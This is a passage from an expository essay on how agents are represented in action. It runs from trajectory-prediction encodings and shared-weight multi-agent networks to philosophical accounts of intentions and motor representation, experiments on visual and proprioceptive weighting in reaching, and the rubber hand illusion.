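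*Real-Time Motion Prediction via Heterogeneous Polyline Transformer with Relative Pose Encoding* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2023) compared the encodings on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each network made six predictions of a road user's path over the next eight seconds, and the error was the distance between the end of the closest prediction and the true position. The same network design had an average error of 1.69 metres with scene-centred inputs and 1.15 metres, about a third less, with pairwise-relative inputs. An agent-centred network of a different design reached 1.16 metres, but needed 100 rounds of training, compared with 60 for the others.

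The agent-centred network took a lot of computation to run. On the graphics card used, it could handle at most 48 road users and took 140 milliseconds. Once it had processed the map and could reuse the result, the pairwise-relative network made predictions for 64 in 37 milliseconds. *Narrowing the Coordinate-frame Gap in Behavior Prediction Models* (2022) reports that scene-centred networks can be up to 15 times more efficient than agent-centred ones in busy scenes. Training a scene-centred network to imitate an agent-centred one improved its performance by 7.8 per cent on the Waymo data, recovering some of the lost accuracy without a separate run for each car.

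Zhao, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *DRoPE*, explain how these costs grow with the number of road users, N:

agent-centred encoding: N times the computing time

pairwise-relative encoding: N² relations to store

Doubling the number of road users from 64 to 128 quadruples the number of relations from 4,096 to 16,384. Engineers therefore usually include only the relations between each road user and its nearest neighbours, as Zhang and colleagues did. This saves memory but can lose the benefit of the relative encoding.

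Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling*, found an example of this in simulated traffic. They gave several versions of one network a second of recorded traffic and had each produce 32 simulations of the next eight seconds. They trained the scene-centred version on randomly rotated and shifted scenes, to teach it that absolute position doesn't matter. To fit the pairwise-relative version into memory, they limited each road user to eight others and four pieces of the map. Their own design, DriveGATr, took in the whole scene. In the table, realism is a score for how closely the simulations resemble real traffic, and error is the closest simulation's average distance from the true paths.

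| Encoding | Realism | Error | Time to run | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene-centred | 0.726 | 1.67 m | 43 ms | 3.3 GB |
| Pairwise-relative, near neighbours only | 0.725 | 1.75 m | 82 ms | 15.2 GB |
| DriveGATr | 0.762 | 1.42 m | 58 ms | 6.4 GB |

The pairwise-relative version took almost twice as long as the scene-centred one and was no more accurate. When Xu and colleagues restricted DriveGATr to four pieces of map per road user, its realism fell from 0.762 to 0.748 on a small validation sample. The restricted view therefore probably explains at least part of the poor result.

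DriveGATr avoids storing the relations by letting them emerge from a multiplication that the network performs anyway. Networks of this kind, called transformers, compare two items by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose one car is at (a, b) and another at (c, d). The first contributes the list (1, a² + b², a, b) and the second contributes (−c² − d², −1, 2c, 2d). Then

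first list · second list = −[(a − c)² + (b − d)²]

This comparison equals the negative squared distance between the cars, so it stays the same if someone rotates or shifts the whole scene. It depends on the cars' relative positions, even though each car needs only lists computed from its own position. A later step converts the network's geometric information into each car's own coordinates, because the actions the network chooses, such as a slight left turn, are relative to the car.

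Xu and colleagues also rotated a scene by 90 degrees and moved it 100 metres. The scene-centred network then sent the cars along noticeably different paths, even though nothing about the traffic had changed, while DriveGATr's paths stayed the same.

*DRoPE* uses a similar idea. It rotates each car's list of numbers by an angle that depends on the car's position or heading, so that comparing two lists reveals how the cars differ in position or heading. Zhao and colleagues report that explicit pairwise encoding needs four to six times as many operations and, when limited to the 50 nearest neighbours, has a slightly higher error (1.39 metres against 1.37). Xu and colleagues rebuilt the method without the original code and got a much higher error, 1.92 metres. They used a variant that Zhao and colleagues had found to be weaker, but only by about 5 centimetres, which explains little of the gap.

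### One network in many bodies

Engineers often want a team of agents to learn together, for instance several robots that must spread out across a room. They can train a separate network for each robot, but then each one has to learn everything for itself. It is more efficient to train one network on everybody's experience and put a copy in every robot. The choice of action then depends on the shared weights, θ, and the agent's observation, o:

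action of agent i = f(θ, oᵢ)

If two robots have the same weights and observation, f has the same inputs and must give the same output. The robots are like two people who share all their relevant beliefs and desires, except that nothing else could make the robots act differently.

Random choice helps only a little. Suppose two robots must choose different doors, and the network picks the left door with probability p. The chance that they choose differently is 2p(1 − p), which is at most a half.

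The usual remedy is to give each agent a number and include it in the input:

action of agent i = f(θ, oᵢ, i)

Programmers usually write the number as a row of zeros with a single 1, so agent 3 in a team of four receives (0, 0, 1, 0). This row stands for the agent much as the colour in a register stands for one of Teller's robots. But the network has to learn from experience how to turn the number into behaviour, because no programmer writes a rule for what agent 3 should do.

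J. K. Terry and colleagues called this "agent indication" in *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They proved that a shared network with such a signal can in principle converge to the best policy for every agent, though later experiments showed how hard it can be to train. They also extended the method to agents with different sensors or different sets of actions by padding the inputs and outputs to a common size.

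### Why the numbers get in the way

*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested shared networks on two simple games. One rewards agents for choosing different actions, and the other for choosing the same action. In the repeated version, every agent sees what the whole team did on the previous turn. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs, out of a maximum of 1.

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with numbers |
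|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose differently | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Choose the same | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Without identity numbers, agents sharing one network agreed perfectly but were very poor at differing. The numbers helped them differ, but with sixteen agents they still did far worse than agents with separate networks. The numbers also made agreement harder, although the agents could have agreed by ignoring them.

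Tessera and colleagues traced the trouble to the way training changes the weights. Each agent's experience pushes them in some direction, called a gradient, and two agents' gradients can conflict. A very simple policy shows how. Suppose an agent's score for going left is

score = w · o + vᵢ

where w is a list of weights that every agent uses and vᵢ is a single weight for agent i. Agents 1 and 2 both observe o, but agent 1 should go left and agent 2 should go right. Agent 1's experience adds a multiple of o to w, and agent 2's experience subtracts a multiple of o from w, so they undo each other's changes. Their changes to v₁ and v₂ don't interfere, because those are different weights. If the policy had no observation in it, there would be nothing to conflict over.

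The experiments fit this picture. When Tessera and colleagues removed the observation and gave the network only the agent's number, it did better at choosing different actions for different agents at every team size they tried. The agents' gradients, which had conflicted, became almost independent. This isn't a practical remedy, however, because an agent that receives only its number has no information about its surroundings.

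Their solution, HyperMARL, keeps the number and the observation apart. A second network, called a hypernetwork, takes only the agent's number, or a learned code that stands in for it, and produces the weights of that agent's own policy. The policy then takes only the observation:

θᵢ = h(i)

action of agent i = f(θᵢ, oᵢ)

Tessera and colleagues tested HyperMARL in 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents. In Dispersion, where four agents must take different roles, HyperMARL matched separate networks, while a shared network given identity numbers performed poorly even with longer training. HyperMARL also learned to control a simulated humanoid body divided among 17 agents, where an ordinary shared network did worse. In a set of combat games that favour similar behaviour, it performed about as well as ordinary shared networks. When the team fed the observation into the hypernetwork as well, performance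 dropped in both tasks they checked, which supports their explanation.

The learned codes also changed with the task. They started at right angles, with a distance of 1.0 between each pair. The average distance fell to 0.88 after four agents learned to go to the same place, but stayed at about 1.01 when each agent had its own destination. So the hypernetwork had partly learned to ignore the agents' identities when they didn't matter for the task.

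HyperMARL's main drawback is the number of weights it needs. In its simplest form, the hypernetwork stores a full set of policy weights for every agent, plus one set that they share. With 30 agents and 10,000 weights per policy, that is 310,000 weights, slightly more than the 300,000 that 30 separate networks would need. A more complex hypernetwork can share more between agents but has extra weights of its own.

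Giving a shared network ordinary identity numbers is sometimes enough. In a navigation task with frequent feedback, such networks performed about as well as HyperMARL in teams of two and four, even when each agent had a different goal. HyperMARL performed best only in teams of eight.

Tessera and colleagues also describe two rival methods from 2025. GradPS looks for individual units in the network where agents' gradients conflict, copies those units, and assigns each copy to a group of agents whose gradients are compatible. CASH replaces the identity number with a description of what the agent can do, and is meant to work with new kinds of agent without further training. An identity number can't do this, because it contains no information about an agent the network has never trained with.

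### Four cars at a crossing

The answers to the four questions differ for the two formats, and so do the conditions under which each works well.

| | Relative description | Identity number |
|---|---|---|
| What stands for the agent? | Often nothing, or only the origin of the coordinates | A number in the input |
| What does the action system accept? | Commands relative to the body, such as "kick ahead" | The same kind of command |
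| What converts one into the other? | Looking, or a change of coordinates | Weights that training has linked to each number |
| What does it cost? | Constant looking, or computing and memory that grow with the number of agents | Training time, conflicting gradients and sometimes extra weights |
| When is it cheap? | When agents in similar surroundings should act alike | When a fixed team has lasting roles |
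| When does it fail? | When agents with the same view must act differently | When a new agent joins or someone mixes up the numbers |

Most traffic networks can use the same weights for every car without numbering the cars, because the cars rarely have the same view. But suppose four identical cars reach a crossing at the same moment, one from each side, and all want to go straight on. Each has a car to its left, one to its right and one opposite, so their descriptions in agent-centred coordinates are identical. A shared network that always picks its highest-scoring action will therefore make all four go or all four wait. DriveGATr guarantees that rotating the scene makes no difference, which rules out any other result.

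If the cars choose at random, each going with probability p, the chance that exactly one goes is

4p(1 − p)³

This probability is at most about 42 per cent, when p is a quarter. Scene-centred coordinates would break the tie, because only one car is on the north side. Identity numbers would also break it if the car with the lowest number went first and each car could find out the others' numbers. On a real road, one car usually arrives slightly before the others, and a relative description can include that difference.

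## Reaching for a cup: from intention to movement

Controlling a simulated car only requires choosing a turn and a speed. Reaching for a cup requires moving the shoulder, elbow, wrist and fingers together, and the hand alone has over 20 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. A person could express this decision as "I will take the cup", which doesn't mention any of these joints.

The right joint angles also depend on whose arm it is. Consider a simplified arm that moves in a flat plane, with an upper arm of length a, a forearm and hand of length b, and a cup at distance d from the shoulder. The angle φ inside the elbow has to satisfy

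cos φ = (a² + b² − d²) / 2ab

If the upper arm is 30 centimetres long, the forearm and hand together are 40, and the cup is 50 centimetres from the shoulder, the elbow has to be at 90 degrees. Someone whose arm is a tenth longer needs an angle of about 80 degrees, because at 90 her hand would be 5 centimetres beyond the cup. Both people can think "I will take the cup" without knowing how long their forearms are.

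"I" stands for the agent in the thought, if anything does. Controlling her arm relies on estimates of where its parts are and how they fit together, and these estimates stand for her much as readings from joint sensors did for JP-B4. Philosophers disagree about how she gets from the thought to controlling her arm.

### Two goals that have to match

Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that motor representations can specify outcomes, such as grasping a cup, as well as muscle contractions. They cite experiments with ordinary pliers, which grip when the hand closes, and reverse pliers, which grip when it opens. Some signals in the motor system went with the grasping, whichever way the hand moved. An intention also specifies an outcome, so one person's reach has two goals, one specified by the intention and the other by the motor representation.

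Butterfill and Sinigaglia give an example in which a spinning wheel is about to plunge you into freezing water. You see a lever on one side and a button on the other, and decide to pull the lever. If all goes well, you form motor representations of reaching for, grasping and pulling that same lever. They call the problem of explaining why the goals of your intention and your motor representations match, when the match is not accidental, the interface problem. They count two outcomes as matching if one would normally cause or make up the other, at least in part. Closing your fingers round the handle and lifting therefore matches taking the cup.

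Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that the two states have different formats, which makes the match between them harder to explain. Their argument rests partly on the ways people imagine acting. Someone who has only read about basketball can think about taking a shot, but a former player can also imagine it in a way that feels like doing it. This second kind of imagining takes about as long as the real movement, and it is harder when the movement would be awkward. It normally doesn't work for an object that is clearly out of reach, although you can easily suppose in words that your arms are three metres long.

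A test with pictures supports the same conclusion. People judging whether a rotated picture shows a left or a right hand make more mistakes if the position would be awkward for their own hand. They show no such effect with rotated letters. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which impairs motor representation, can do both tasks, but their performance doesn't differ between hands and letters. Both groups see the same pictures and answer the same questions, so Butterfill and Sinigaglia attribute the difference to format.

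An agent needs a belief about how far she herself can reach to work out in thought that a shelf is too high. But when she represents an action in the motor format, the limits of her body constrain what she can represent, whether or not she has such a belief.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia reject two simple explanations of how intentions and motor representations come to match. The first is that the sight of a cup might trigger both, but people also form intentions that nothing in view has triggered. The second is that some process might translate the intention into the motor format, but they object that nobody knows anything about this process or even how to investigate it.

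Their own answer uses pointing. If you point to a line on a map and say "Follow this route!", you don't have to describe the route, because the map does. Similarly, a surgeon might mentally rehearse several ways of gripping a delicate structure with tweezers, settle on one and think "Do that!" The word "that" refers to a type of grip, and the motor representation in the rehearsal determines which. Someone who has acquired a concept of grasping in this way can use it later without rehearsing again. Such an intention can leave out the joint angles because it defers to a motor representation that deals with them.

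Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, object that an intention has to pick out the right motor representation before it can defer to it, just as you have to find the right line on a map before you can point to it. Butterfill and Sinigaglia don't explain how an intention does this. The surgeon's intention can pick out the rehearsed grip because it is already in mind. Most people who pick up a cup haven't rehearsed anything, but something still has to select grasping instead of pushing.

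### Concepts that come from doing

Mylopoulos and Pacherie fill this gap with concepts that people acquire by acting. A figure-skating fan who has never skated may have a concept that lets her recognise a triple salchow every time, but that concept doesn't enable her to perform one. A skater who can do the jump also has what Mylopoulos and Pacherie call an executable action concept, which she formed from her own performances.

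Such a concept leads to movement through a motor schema, a stored outline of a type of action with some values left blank. For a reach, it works roughly like this:

1. The agent forms an intention to act here and now that contains the executable concept "reach".
2. The concept activates the schema for reaching, which has blanks for the distance from hand to target, the speed of approach, the angle of the elbow and the elevation of the arm.
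3. She attends to the cup, and what she sees helps to fill in the blanks.

The two people with different arms can share the first step. They differ when they fill in the elbow angle, which is 80 degrees for one and 90 for the other. Each has learned to link the word-like concept to the schema by practicing with her own body, so the effort of the conversion includes that practice.

Butterfill's lecture notes *Mylopoulos and Pacherie's Proposal* raise the worry that an executable concept is a "ready-made solution", because its definition may include the power to produce the right movement, which is what needed explaining. The notes suggest the reply that the concept is only associated with a schema, but they add that the agent also has to act on the right object. A person has a fairly small number of ways to grasp and push, while there are far too many cups and switches for each to have its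 own association.

The notes also report Ellen Fridland's objection that a movement has to keep matching the intention when circumstances change halfway through. In an experiment that Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe, people reached for targets that suddenly moved, and they adjusted their reaches quickly and without trouble. They became aware of the move only almost half a second after it happened, and they didn't notice their own adjustments, so a new intention can't have caused them. Perhaps the original intention selected the target and the motor system followed the target from then on.

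Burnston (2017), in *Interface problems in the explanation of action*, argues that intentions don't determine motor representations at all. An intention to pick up a cup is compatible with many grips, forces and angles of approach. A schema doesn't solve this problem, because one general enough to cover all cups doesn't specify the movement needed for a particular cup. Burnston compares an intention to a grocery list. On this view, an intention only biases the agent towards certain kinds of action, and perception and the surroundings determine much of what the intention leaves open.

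Mylopoulos and Pacherie agree that intentions bias movements without determining them. They reply that their schemas leave blanks for this reason, so Burnston is wrong to count them as opponents. The reply seems fair, and it reduces the disagreement to how much the schema contributes. It also leaves less to explain about how intentions and movements match. An intention to take the cup only has to make elbow angles that bring the hand to the cup much more likely than angles that knock it over, without containing or selecting one exact angle.

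### Intentions that are partly motor

In *On the Interface Between Action Concepts and Intentions to Act*, Zipoli Caiani and Ferretti argue that both proposals tacitly rely on translation. In their view, the motor system represents the concept "grasp" in the same format as the outcome of grasping, and that concept is a component of the intention "I will grasp the cup". An intention is therefore already partly motor, so there are not two wholly different formats to connect.

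This would explain why "grasp" leads to grasping, but it is less helpful in explaining how "I" and "the cup" connect with a particular arm and a place within its reach. And if "grasp" is in the motor format, the agent combines it with concepts in another format when she reasons that she is thirsty, that the cup contains water and that she should therefore grasp it. Butterfill and Sinigaglia say that a single piece of reasoning can't combine two formats. Zipoli Caiani and Ferretti may be right that it does, but then the difficulty is to explain how the formats combine within a thought, rather than how thought connects with movement.

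Joshua Shepherd goes further and proposes that some intentions have two contents, one in each format. The evidence comes from reaching experiments that Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe. People reach for a target without seeing their arm, while a screen shows them a distorted version of its path. When the experimenters let them compensate by deliberately aiming at a neighbouring target, their errors disappear at first, but then their reaches begin to drift again. The motor system keeps adapting to the distortion, now relative to the place they are aiming at.

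Shepherd infers that the intention to aim there has motor content, because it determines the location around which the motor system learns. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that the result shows only close coordination, which is also possible between two states in different formats. The experiment is consistent with both readings. It does show that movements can gradually stop matching an intention that stays the same, causing people to miss their targets.

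*The do-able solution to the interface problem* (2025) denies that intentions have a propositional format. Most philosophers treat intending as an attitude to a proposition, such as *that I take the cup*. A minority disagree, and the paper argues that their best reason for doing so also explains away the interface problem.

If the object of an intention is something to do, such as *to take the cup*, it contains no "I" to convert, just as there would be none if François simply intended to duck. Butterfill and Sinigaglia have a reason to resist this view. Someone can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours without having decided which bridges, and they think such intentions require a propositional format. Even if they are wrong, "to take the cup" doesn't specify an elbow angle, and a person with a longer arm needs a different one. The account may remove a puzzle about how a proposition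 can guide a muscle, but it doesn't explain where the angle comes from.

### Translation as a skill

Christensen (2020), in *The skill of translating thought into action*, accepts that people translate intentions into movements, a process that the others try to avoid. Researchers on motor control have long assumed that this translation happens, and Christensen sees our ignorance of how it works as a reason to investigate. The translation only has to link each intention, new or old, to a movement that suits it, and need not preserve content exactly.

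The main argument is that associations don't fully explain new actions, because they can connect only representations that already exist. A practised tennis player can return a ball that arrives at a height and speed she has never met before, and in doing so she links a new intention to a new movement. Schemas with blanks partly answer this argument, since one schema can produce any number of movements. But something has to fill in the blanks appropriately, and that looks like translation in Christensen's sense.

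Christensen also argues that thought and movement are less separate than the problem suggests. In one experiment, people opened drawers and turned over cups while memorising letters on the undersides. The movements made their memory worse, so planning them seems to use some of the same resources as conscious thought. A patient known as DF, whose brain damage impairs her recognition of objects, grasps things with normal skill but struggles to choose the right part to hold, such as the handle. Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe how knowledge affects healthy people's grips. Two familiar British brands of matchbox differ in size by 25 per cent. People opened their fingers wider for a shrunken replica of the larger brand than for a genuine box of the smaller brand, though the two were the same size.

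Translating thoughts into movements would take a lot of effort if a learner had to connect everything she could think with every movement she could make. Christensen uses the term "representational distance" for how hard it is to map one system onto another. For example, a Jane Austen novel is easier to translate into Spanish than into Mandarin. Intermediate steps can break up a long distance. A speaker goes from an idea to a sentence, then to words, sounds and movements of the tongue, and each step is much shorter than going straight from the idea to the tongue. Children also begin with a few crude movements, so they can learn simple links first and build on them.

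Owls show how a nervous system can learn such links. An owl locates a mouse from small differences in the timing and loudness of the sound at its two ears, and these differences depend on the size of the owl's head. When researchers fitted young owls with spectacles that shifted everything they saw to one side, the owls at first misjudged where things were. After several weeks they were accurate again. Cells that had responded to sounds from one direction now responded to sounds from another, shifted by the same amount as the owls' vision.

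Christensen presents this as the kind of mechanism that could support more abstract links. The owl's task is easier in one respect, because sight and hearing both give it directions in space. "I will take the cup" doesn't give a direction, and the owl research doesn't explain how anyone gets one from that sentence. Once the person has looked at the cup, however, her problem is much like the owl's. She knows where the cup is relative to her eyes but needs to know where it is relative to her arm. Experimenters have measured how demanding this part of the conversion is.

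### One hand in two places

You can usually tell where your hand is by sight or by proprioception, the sense of where your limbs are. In *Flexible strategies for sensory integration during motor planning*, Sober and Sabes (2005) measured how much people rely on each when they plan a reach. Sober's thesis of the same title (2005) describes their first experiment in detail.

Seven people sat at a table with their right arm hidden under a drape. A brace held the wrist, so they could move only the shoulder and elbow. A mirror made a white spot appear at the fingertip, or 6 centimetres to its left or right. The participants then reached for one of eight targets on a circle with a radius of 18 centimetres. The spot vanished after the finger had moved 5 millimetres, so nobody could correct a reach by watching it. Each person made 160 reaches, and the experimenters mixed the shifts at random so that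 people couldn't get used to them.

Planning such a reach takes two steps, and each needs an estimate of where the hand is:

movement = position of target − estimated position of hand

joint command = movement, converted for the estimated posture of the arm

The first step is the walker's subtraction again. If you think your hand is further left than it is, you reach too far to the right for a target straight ahead. You also veer to the right for a target near your chest, which from the hand's point of view is an error in the opposite rotational direction. A mistake in the second step has a different effect. A given bend of the elbow moves the hand in a direction that depends on the posture of the arm, so a leftward mistake about the hand rotates reaches clockwise for every target. The two patterns of error allowed Sober and Sabes to separate the steps. They described each estimate as a mixture:

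estimated position = α × seen position + (1 − α) × felt position

The weight on vision, α, was about 0.9 for the first step and 0.3 for the second. With a shift of 6 centimetres, the first estimate is therefore 5.4 centimetres from the true position of the hand, and the second is 1.8 centimetres away. The person plans a single reach using two estimates of her hand's position that are 3.6 centimetres apart.

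Sober argues that the brain combines the senses differently depending on what it is calculating. The movement towards a visible target is easiest to work out from the seen position of the hand, and the command to the joints from the felt position of the arm. Many models of perception predict instead that an agent has a single best estimate of where she is, with each sense weighted by its precision.

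The weight on vision in the first step also depends on the kind of target. In a later experiment, people reached either for a visible target or for the unseen index finger of their other hand. The weight was 0.88 for the visible target and 0.42 for the finger. If they had relied on vision as much for the finger as for the visible target, they would have had to compare a seen hand with a felt finger.

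### When the conversion adds noise

Converting a seen position into one the arm can use requires the angles of the eyes, head and joints, which people sense imperfectly. Schlicht and Schrater (2007), in *Impact of Coordinate Transformation Uncertainty on Human Sensorimotor Control*, point out that the conversion adds these errors to those already in the seen position. In their experiment, people looked in different directions while reaching to grasp an object that stayed in one place and was sometimes hidden. Turning the eyes away from straight ahead makes the conversion less certain, and when people couldn't see the object, they adjusted how wide they opened the hand to allow for the added uncertainty.

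A small calculation shows why the extra noise should change the weight on vision. Statisticians measure noise by its variance, the average squared error. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is biased, the best mixture weights each by the inverse of its variance:

weight on vision = (1/V) / (1/V + 1/B)

variance of the mixture = 1 / (1/V + 1/B)

Here V is the variance of the visual estimate and B is the variance of the bodily one. If both equal 1, vision gets a weight of one half and the mixture has a variance of 0.50. Suppose the conversion also adds a variance of 1. The converted visual estimate then has a variance of 1 + 1, or 2.

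| Where the comparison takes place | V | B | Weight on vision | Variance of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion noise | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Bodily coordinates | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Visual coordinates | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The variance goes up by a third, so the typical error is about 15 per cent larger. Using both senses is still better than relying on feeling alone, which has a variance of 1. A person who ignored the conversion noise and kept the weight at one half would have a variance of 0.75. By trusting the converted signal less, she can recover some, but not all, of the lost precision.

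In both the table and Sober and Sabes's results, vision gets more weight in visual coordinates than in bodily ones. The formula matches their weights of 0.9 and 0.3 exactly if the felt position has three times the variance of the seen position, and conversion in either direction adds six times the seen position's variance. This match is weak evidence, because two unknown quantities can usually be adjusted to fit two results. The third result is a better test. If people compared the unseen finger with their hand purely in bodily coordinates, the weight on vision should again be 0.3, but it was 0.42.

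Tagliabue and McIntyre (2014), in *A modular theory of multisensory integration for motor control*, propose that it might fall in between because the brain compares the hand with the target in several coordinate systems at once and then combines the comparisons. A mixture of four parts bodily to one part visual would give 0.42. *The influence of target sensory modality on motor planning may reflect errors* suggests that such differences between targets may instead come from errors in the conversions themselves. A systematic error in a conversion shifts every reach the same way, and weighting each sense according to its noise doesn't correct that shift.

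Tilting the head can produce both kinds of error. Burns and Blohm, in *Multi-sensory weights depend on contextual noise in reference frame transformations*, had seven people reach with the head upright or tilted towards a shoulder. They had to account for the tilt in order to use what they saw. Someone who misjudges the tilt by 2 degrees will misplace an object 20 centimetres from the centre of gaze by about 7 millimetres. The participants' reaches showed such errors and were also more variable when the head was tilted. The tilt changed how much weight the participants gave to vision and proprioception.

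*Quantifying effects of stochasticity in reference frame transformations on posterior distributions* (2015) reanalysed these reaches. When the head was tilted, their spread did not follow the bell-shaped curve that simple models assume. The calculation above is therefore limited, because adding variances does not describe the shape of the errors. An uncertain rotation also affects objects far from the centre of gaze more than those near it, so conversion noise varies across a scene.

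More recent work applies a similar idea to forces. Someone swinging a skipping rope has to learn how its pull depends on her movements, and may later need that knowledge with her arm in another position. Leib and Franklin (2025) propose that people store this knowledge in several coordinate systems and give the most weight to the most reliable one. Their model was significantly better than earlier theories at predicting how people's learning carried over to new arm positions.

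### Predictions in place of commands

Some neuroscientists would describe the whole process differently. *Neural mechanisms of sensory-motor integration in manual tasks* (Marangon, Styrkowiec and Stoianov, 2026) describes a growing view that the brain constantly predicts its own sensations, including those its actions will cause. Active inference, a theory developed by Karl Friston and others, extends this view to motor commands, which it treats as predictions of what the body will feel.

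Suppose your elbow is at 120 degrees and needs to be at 90. The brain predicts the signals that the muscles would send if the elbow were already at 90. The actual signals differ, and a reflex in the spinal cord contracts the muscles in proportion to the difference:

muscle activity = gain × (predicted sensation − actual sensation)

As the elbow bends, the difference shrinks, and the movement stops when the sensation matches the prediction. A thermostat set above the room's temperature works similarly.

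The brain could also get rid of the difference by changing its prediction to 120 degrees, but then the arm would never move. According to the theory, the brain avoids this by temporarily giving less weight to what it currently feels. People make the same kind of adjustment when they trust a noisy conversion less, but here it also makes them briefly less sensitive to where the arm really is.

In active inference, the state that controls a movement has the same format as the state that registers it, so the brain needs no separate code for commands. Active inference also makes part of the calculation easier. Calculating the hand's position from the joint angles is simple, but the reverse is harder because many combinations of shoulder, elbow and wrist angles put the hand in the same place. A brain that predicts its sensations can use the easier calculation, adjusting the angles until the predicted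 hand position reaches the cup.

But the reflex responds only to signals from the muscles. When someone sees a cup 50 centimetres away, her brain needs a model of her arm to predict an elbow angle of 90 degrees. If the brain of the person whose arm is a tenth longer had the wrong arm length and predicted 90 degrees, her reflexes would bring her elbow to exactly that angle. Everything would feel as predicted, but her hand would be 5 centimetres past the cup. She would have to see or touch something to discover the mistake.

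So the theory moves the last step of the conversion, from joint angles to muscle activity, into the reflexes. The earlier steps remain, and the theory's supporters describe them as a hierarchy in which each level predicts the one below, from a goal at the top, such as having the cup, to the feeling of a bent elbow at the bottom. This hierarchy resembles Christensen's chain of short translations, and building it requires the same learning.

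Ian Waterman, who has no sense of limb position below the neck, is hard for the theory to explain. His muscles send back no signal for a reflex to compare with a prediction, yet he can move his arms. A supporter of the theory could reply that, without that signal, the prediction goes straight to the muscles and makes them contract. In that case, the prediction works just like an ordinary motor command, and Waterman has to look at his arm to know when to stop.

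## The rubber hand and the shape labelled "me"

To plan a reach, a person needs an estimate of where her hand is. Sober and Sabes misled people about their hand's position by showing them a spot of light in the wrong place. A rubber hand and two paintbrushes can have a similar effect, and they also make many people feel that the rubber hand is their own. Experimenters can therefore use them to test whether representing something as one's own changes how one's hand moves.

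Botvinick and Cohen described the rubber hand illusion in 1998. The participant's own hand is hidden, a rubber hand lies in view beside it, and an experimenter strokes both at the same time. According to *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement*, 10 to 12 seconds of stroking is usually enough to produce the illusion, and a delay of more than 300 milliseconds between the seen and felt strokes breaks it. Researchers therefore use delayed, or asynchronous, stroking for comparison. They then cover the rubber hand and ask the participant where her own hand is. After synchronous stroking she tends to place it too close to the rubber hand, an error psychologists call proprioceptive drift. The feeling of owning the rubber hand is a separate effect, and *The Rubber Hand Illusion* reports that the two don't always occur together.

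### Pointing with a misplaced hand

If a person has only one estimate of where her hand is, and it drifts 5 centimetres to the left, her reaches should be off by 5 centimetres too. *The where of bodily awareness* (Mandrigin, 2019) describes two tasks that Marjolein Kammers and colleagues used to test this. In the judging task, an experimenter moved her index fingers along a board above the participants' hands, and participants said when her fingers were level with their own. In the reaching task, participants pointed with one unseen hand to the other. After synchronous stroking, they misjudged where the stroked hand was but pointed accurately both to it and with it.

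The participants then judged the position of the stroked hand again and still placed it too close to the rubber one. *Knowing where and knowing how to get there* (Bownds, 2008) reprints the abstract, in which Kammers and colleagues conclude that the illusion doesn't mislead people's movements and that it persists after they move. Its persistence is more surprising, because an accurate movement shows that the person has accurate information about her hand, yet she didn't use it when asked a moment later where the hand was.

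Kammers, Longo and colleagues (2009), in *Specificity and coherence of body representations*, considered whether the illusion had not affected reaching because people sat still during the stroking. They replaced the rubber hand with a video image of the participant's own right hand, shown in front of the middle of the body. Twelve people watched it for a minute, either live or with an extra half-second delay. Sometimes they tapped their index finger, and sometimes an experimenter moved it with a thread. Then they either read the position of their fingertip off a ruler or pointed quickly at the base of a stick. As in Sober and Sabes's experiment, someone who thinks her hand is 5 centimetres to the left of its real position should miss by 5 centimetres to the right.

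On the ruler, people's judgements moved 5.3 centimetres towards the image after live video and 1.0 centimetre after delayed video. Their pointing errors corresponded to shifts of only 0.4 and 0.9 centimetres. This difference was not significant and was in the wrong direction, with the larger shift after delayed video. The sample was only twelve people, but the statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −1.2 to 0.2 centimetres for the live-minus-delayed difference in pointing. An effect as large as the 4.3-centimetre effect on judgement is therefore very unlikely.

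People's pointing didn't become susceptible to the illusion when they moved the finger themselves, either. It shifted slightly more after they had tapped (0.8 centimetres against 0.6), but this difference did not depend on whether the video was live.

### Two representations or two conversions

Kammers and colleagues explain such results by distinguishing the body schema from the body image. The body schema represents where the parts of the body are, mainly from proprioception, and people use it to control movements as they make them. The body image is a longer-lasting representation of the body's physical structure that draws on knowledge and past experience, and people use it for perceptual judgements. On this account, the illusion changes the body image but not the body schema.

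Some patients seem to have lost one and kept the other. People with numbsense feel nothing when someone touches the affected arm, and they can only guess when asked to show the place on a diagram, but they can reliably point to it on the arm itself with their other hand. Mandrigin also describes two stroke patients who could feel touches on the hand. KE located them better on a diagram than on his own hand, while JO did better on her own hand.

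Mandrigin argues that neither KE nor the illusion shows that people have two representations of the body. The judging and reaching tasks require different conversions:

judging: felt position of the hand → position on something visible

reaching: felt position of the hand → movement of the other arm

During synchronous stroking, a person seems to see and feel a single stroke in two different places. The brain may treat this as an error in its mapping between sight and touch, and correct it. If it corrects only that mapping, judgements will drift while reaches stay accurate, even though the brain has only one representation of where the hand is. People do recalibrate in this way. When Hermann von Helmholtz wore prism spectacles that shifted everything he saw to the left, he at first reached too far to the left. His aim improved with practice, and when he took the spectacles off he reached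 too far to the right.

This explanation fits reaches from one unseen hand to the other, because they involve no visible position. It is harder to apply to the video experiment, in which people moved an unseen hand to a visible stick. If the mapping between seen and felt positions had shifted, those movements should have gone wrong too. Mandrigin could reply that people convert a visible target into a movement by a separate route, which the video didn't affect. But she defends her explanation partly on the grounds that it assumes less than its rival, and adding a route weakens that argument.

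Sober and Sabes's results are also hard to fit into a simple division between image and schema. Their participants used two different estimates of the hand's position to plan a single reach, and both estimates served movement.

### Reaches that follow the rubber hand

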